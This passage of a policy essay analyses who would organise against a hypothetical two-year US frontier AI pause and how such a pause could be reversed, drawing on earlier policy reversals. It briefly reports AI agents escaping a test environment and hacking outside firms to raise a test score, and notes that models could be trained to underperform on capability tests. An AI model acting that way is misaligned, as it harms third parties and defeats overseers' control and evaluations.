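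The judges refused to raise money, and their supporters only began radio and direct mail advertising less than three weeks before the vote. This is one of the clearer examples of winners failing to contest a decision when they had the means to do so. Three judges lost their seats as a result, but same-sex marriage stayed legal in Iowa.

Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage had since fallen to 65 percent by May 2026, and that among Republicans it fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent. The decline began seven years after *Obergefell*, too late to be an immediate reaction to the ruling. Gallup notes that it came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes, which fits the idea that elites lead opinion on such issues. An experiment that measures attitudes minutes after someone reads a story could not detect this kind of change.

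### What these cases cannot establish

Organized opposition and reversal are only loosely related once the less famous cases are included:

| | Main policy fell | Main policy has held |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong organized opposition** | *Roe*; Prohibition; stem cell limit; 1988 Medicare law; state marriage bans; Biden's AI order | Clean Air Act; ACA; *Dobbs*; Massachusetts marriage ruling; Massachusetts gun law |
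| **Little organized opposition** | Virus research pause | Controllers' dismissal; savings and loan rescue; benefits after drug convictions |

The lower left box may be nearly empty because policies that lapse quietly attract little research. The numbers in the other boxes are no better a guide to how common each outcome is, because nobody chose these cases at random. To estimate how often landmark victories fall, researchers would have to list every one from a given period, whatever happened to it later, and follow each for the same number of years.

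Several of the cases are also too recent to classify. *Dobbs* is four years old, and the AI rules are younger. A 2021 version of this table would have listed *Roe* as a policy that held, a year before *Dobbs* overturned it.

There are too few cases to separate the conditions from one another. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and most of those combinations never occur here. The cases also aren't independent. The Christian right fought both abortion and same-sex marriage, and Americans for Prosperity opposed both the ACA and the public unions, so the apparent general pattern may partly reflect the history of one conservative coalition.

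Nearly all the evidence is American. Losers in the United States have an unusual number of venues for fighting a policy, and donors can spend freely on elections, but national laws are hard to repeal. In a country with a strong parliamentary majority and fewer independent courts, opposition might be less prolonged but reversals after an election might come faster. Some comparative research exists, including work on carbon pricing in Australia and Canada listed in the BACKLASH project's *Policy outputs*, which also gives disputes among elites a central role. But carbon pricing raises prices for almost everyone, and a ban on a particular kind of research would distribute its burdens very differently.

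## Who would organize against a frontier AI pause

Suppose Congress barred companies from training any AI model more capable than the strongest existing ones. The ban would last two years unless Congress renewed it, and companies could keep selling the models they already had. No such law is close to passing. It would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of Donald Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown. But a specific scenario makes it possible to work out who would lose what and how they could respond.

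The closest published design is in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests a temporary pause while the government prepares more precise rules. Companies would have to use all of their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. They would have none left for training but would keep earning money.

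The closest bill, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is stricter than the two-year scenario. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's 2023 order, and would stop work on them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems in the meantime. People who recklessly broke parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligent AI, which the scenario would not.

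### What each group would lose

| Group | Main loss | Means | Likely allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Expected growth in the value of their shares | Campaign money | Laboratories, Republican leaders |
| Laboratories | Their next products | Revenue, lobbyists, technical knowledge | Investors, large customers |
| Chip and data center firms | Orders for new training hardware | Revenue, promises of local jobs | Construction firms, some governors |
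| Start-ups | Better models to build on, and a chance to overtake the leaders | Founders' public voice | Venture capital firms |
| Open-model developers | Little, unless the threshold is low | Many users, software that is hard to police | Start-ups, academics |
| Researchers | Experiments on new models | Credibility with Congress and the press | Universities, laboratories |
| Patients | Treatments that better models might have found sooner | Public sympathy, existing charities | Medical researchers, drug companies |
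| Users | Improvements they expected | Votes | No obvious organization |
| Security officials | Part of the US lead over China | Classified information, access to the president | Defence companies, Trump |

A pause would cost investors and laboratories more in future growth than in present income. A company that stopped training would keep its subscribers and avoid paying for its next training run, so its profits might rise for a while. But TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that these companies' valuations depend on expected breakthroughs. Opponents of a pause would therefore have a large loss to recover and the money to fight the pause. Prohibition, by contrast, took away the income that brewers could have used to fight it.

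The pause would also affect laboratories unequally. The one with the best model would have to wait while its rivals caught up, since they could still train models as capable as that one. A company in fourth place might prefer a two-year pause to falling further behind.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, usually trail the best commercial systems and could gain in the same way. They would have more to fear from the Sanders–Casar bill, because many people use open models in order to modify them. Open-model developers have some powerful allies. In July 2026 several AI companies signed a letter supporting open models, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Anthropic did not sign, and said three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model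 on the outputs of another's.

Start-ups that build products on existing models would lose little at first, but some founders oppose even milder rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked a plan that would apply only to frontier companies. As Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarizes his argument, firms with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then shut everyone else out. His objection is about who will hold power in the industry, so an exemption for small companies might not satisfy him.

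A pause's effect on chip makers would depend largely on what happens to the computing power that training now uses. If companies must sell it to customers, existing data centers stay busy, but companies have less reason to order new ones. Many supporters of slower development also want tighter controls on selling chips to China, which could close a second market to chip makers. Data centers are so unpopular that their owners would make poor public spokesmen against a pause.

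Patients would be the most sympathetic opponents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-year delay would matter a great deal to a patient like him. California's stem cell campaign showed how much money and support such hopes can attract. But medical researchers could still use existing models during a pause, and nobody could identify the patients the next model would have saved. A patients' campaign against the pause would probably need rich donors who already wanted it to end.

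Most users would lose nothing they already have under a pause, so repealing it would not attract the kind of mass support that protected the Affordable Care Act from repeal. This could change if the law stopped companies from repairing their products. A ban on modification like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill might prevent a developer from correcting a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people were using.

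Security officials have reasons both to support and to oppose a pause. It could reduce the US lead over China, but models that carry out unauthorized cyberattacks are also a security problem. Their easiest course would be to ask for a classified exemption rather than oppose the public ban.

### What early repeal would be worth

A donor who thinks only about money should pay for a campaign if it raises the chance of early repeal by *d*, repeal is worth *L*, and the campaign costs *c*, where

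*d × L > c.*

Assume that repeal is worth $100 billion to the industry. Leading the Future, the largest political network opposing strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Spending that much against a pause would break even if it raised the chance of repeal by

*$125 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.125 percentage points,*

or one chance in 800. A single firm that received only a quarter of the gain but paid the whole cost would need four times as much, or half a percentage point. If four equal firms split the bill, each would pay about $31 million and the threshold would return to 0.125.

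| Value of early repeal to the industry | Break-even for the whole industry | Break-even for a firm with a quarter of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.25 points | 5 points |
| $50 billion | 0.25 points | 1 point |
| $100 billion | 0.125 points | 0.5 points |
| $500 billion | 0.025 points | 0.1 points |

The $100 billion is an assumption, but it is small compared with the value of the companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its November stock market launch, so a 7 percent fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $100 billion. Share prices can move that much in a morning. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on November 30, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

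The campaign would also be affordable. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. For a company that just met the research threshold, $125 million would be an eighth of one year's research budget, and the leading laboratories are far above that threshold. Individuals can pay such sums too. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, although all three also cared about other issues.

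The value of repeal would fall as the pause went on. If repealing a two-year pause is worth $100 billion on the first day and that value declines steadily, it is worth $25 billion with six months left. But by then the campaign would really be about whether to renew the pause for another two years, so opponents would have good reason to save their money for that vote.

The formula doesn't show what $125 million would buy. A change of one-eighth of a percentage point is too small to detect, so a donor could lose several elections and still believe the money was well spent. The spending might also backfire. After the 2026 midterms, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit. If he is right, a large, visible campaign could lower the chance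 of repeal, a risk that quiet lobbying for exemptions would avoid.

### A divided industry

The industry would not begin united against a pause. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast AI automates its own development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so signing did not commit anyone to supporting a pause now.

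A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment. They had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest.

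In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He proposed outside evaluators at every frontier company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and eventually coordination with China. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training." He hoped it would gain an extra year or two before models became dangerously capable.

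Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. But Altman also distinguished pacing from stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow, and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

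Both leading laboratories then slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said this had set it back competitively. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones.

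Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Meta has its own super PAC to fight state regulation. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins."

The divisions also exist within individual companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for Leading the Future. On November 30 he and Altman published a statement calling for shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. They wrote that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. These positions are compatible, since an executive can want one rule for all laboratories and oppose separate rules in each state.

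Some employees go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scholz said he was speaking only for himself. Employees like these could testify for a pause with an authority that outside campaigners lack, and their companies would find it awkward to dismiss them, but the employees don't control the companies' lobbying budgets.

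### Whether support for pacing would survive a binding pause

Laboratories should welcome a law that stopped everyone if fear of competitors is their only reason not to stop, but Amodei has other objections to a pause that a binding US law would not address. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

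The companies' voluntary measures are also much shorter than the scenario:

| Measure | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve future ones | 14 days | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks | Voluntary |
| Amodei's proposed legal version of the 14-day wait | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project's limit on using new models for AI research | About 9 months | Proposal |
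| Pause in the scenario | 2 years, renewable | Hypothetical |

Two years is about 17 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose on the day he announced them, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, although other news may have helped. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

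Amodei's legislative plan would let a qualified agency block the training of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a block could last two years or more if safety work stalled. OpenAI's similar proposal would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Both companies therefore support conditional stops in principle, but those stops would end when a company met a safety standard, while the scenario's two-year ban would continue even then.

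Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, praised the second essay but said Anthropic had supported just one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions," Bullock wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He suggested drafting the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

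Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him saying that it should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The two accounts cannot both be right about what Anthropic will do next, and Congress has not yet had a bill that would show which one is.

Based on this evidence, I think both laboratories would probably oppose a flat two-year ban under present conditions and try to replace it with capability thresholds. This prediction would be wrong if safety incidents became much worse.

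Public First, the main network for stricter rules, relies heavily on Anthropic's money. If Anthropic opposed a pause, the pause's defenders might lose that funding.

### Whether a pause would provoke a damaging reaction

The most common warning concerns China. Amodei says that US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-year pause in the United States alone would outlast that lead. The AI Futures Project replies that a US pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling them and sometimes by stealing methods. This is plausible while US laboratories are ahead, but much less reassuring once Chinese developers have caught up and no longer need to copy them.

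The group addresses the problem by suggesting that the United States relax its limits if China accelerates and tighten them if China regulates too. In an example with purely illustrative numbers, regulated development would cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. The remaining risk is enormous, and competition is much of the reason for accepting it.

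A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because companies could generate training data in advance and keep making their software more efficient until the law expired. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both weaknesses in its own design. Whether the pause would still be worthwhile depends on how people used the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of evidence about it, which weakens that objection, though he still opposes a pause.

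Other critics fear the government more than the companies. Le Pogam complains that Amodei gives much attention to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. Some commenters on the AI Futures Project post similarly argued that governments had lost public trust during the COVID-19 pandemic and would use new powers over AI for their own ends. The AI Futures Project replies that some designs are easier to abuse than others. A limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, while case-by-case judgments of risk would let officials punish a company they disliked.

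Conservative critics already offer a simpler explanation of motives. Hot Air argues that Amodei wants rules that his own associates would enforce against his competitors. That charge is harder to make against a full pause, because Anthropic opposes one and would also have to stop. Other critics think milder rules would do more damage than a pause. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that approving models one at a time could become "safety-washing," in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

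The earlier cases give little reason to think that moderation would prevent opposition. Investors built Leading the Future to fight laws that mostly required safety plans and incident reports. The Catholic Church likewise fought modest abortion reforms before *Roe*. An industry campaign already exists, and a pause could bring Anthropic and OpenAI into it. This seems a more serious danger than a sudden turn in public opinion.

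### Routes to reversal

A pause could end formally or lose its force while remaining law. The design of the law would affect how easily opponents could use each route:

| Route | What opponents would need | Design that makes it harder | Design that makes it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | 41 senators, a House majority or a veto | The pause continues until developers meet a safety standard | A fixed end date |
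| Exemptions | Sympathetic officials | Narrow exemptions with published decisions | A broad exception for research or security |
| Courts | A ruling that officials exceeded their powers | A clear statute that defines the covered models | An emergency order or a vague definition |
| New administration | A president unwilling to enforce the law | Auditors with a legal right of access, and parallel state laws | Enforcement at the president's discretion |
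| Rivalry with China | Evidence that China is catching up | An agreement with China, or strict chip controls | A long pause by the United States alone |

Opponents could end the pause most easily by blocking its renewal. They would need the House, 60 senators and the president to repeal it early, but only one of the three obstacles in the table to stop an ordinary renewal bill. The ACA's extra subsidies expired this way. A pause that began in 2027 would come up for renewal in 2029, so the 2028 elections would probably decide whether it was renewed.

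Congress could reverse this advantage by making the pause continue until it voted to end it, or until a safety condition was met. The Sanders–Casar bill takes the second approach, and officials rather than developers must meet its condition. If Congress refused to fund the new department, the pause would continue, so the industry would have a reason to help set the department up. It would also have a reason to press for quick and weak rules, since issuing a new policy was enough to end the pause on virus research.

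Exemptions could make the law ineffective without a vote to repeal it. Safety research is the hardest case, because researchers often need to train models to study them, and the results may also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the exemption to improve its products would then be sharing the improvements with its rivals. The group would start by allocating a small share of computing power to safety research, such as 5 percent, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the system worked. Companies could also donate the computing power to nonprofit researchers, which would give the pause some organized beneficiaries with a reason to defend it.

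The definition of the frontier could fail in a similar way. Computing power is easy to measure, but Anthropic expects the amount needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, so a fixed limit on it would gradually allow more dangerous systems. Limits on capability avoid this problem, but a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He has not said where the limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

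The legal risk depends mostly on whether Congress acts. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already impose a pause with little preparation. One reader disputed this, arguing that no existing statute mentions training runs and that the Supreme Court had recently refused to let a president use emergency economic powers for tariffs. The reader estimated that a new statute and its rules would take four to six years, and that a single judge could suspend the rules during a lawsuit. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and during the pandemic. These are readers' comments, not legal opinions, but they suggest that a law that set the main limits itself would leave less for an agency to write and for companies to challenge.

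A hostile president could leave the law in place and do little to enforce it. Outside evaluators might expose this, but at present they work inside laboratories by invitation, which a company can withdraw. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as the model for his embedded evaluators, have a legal right of entry. State laws would provide a backup if Congress let states enforce their own pauses. A federal law that overrode state laws would make the whole policy depend on one administration.

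Rivalry with China could strengthen every other route, since it gives senators a reason to vote against renewal and officials a reason to grant exemptions. The argument may be less persuasive to the public. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated with voters in the places where her party needed it to. But officials who see secret intelligence could make the argument in private, where outsiders would struggle to check it.

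An agreement with China would greatly weaken the argument. The two countries have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei would pair slower development at home with tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centers. Those controls might protect the US lead for longer but also make an agreement harder to reach. Congress could also let the pause end automatically if China overtook the United States, but it would have to decide who judged whether that had happened, because the companies waiting to resume training would have a strong incentive to say it already had.
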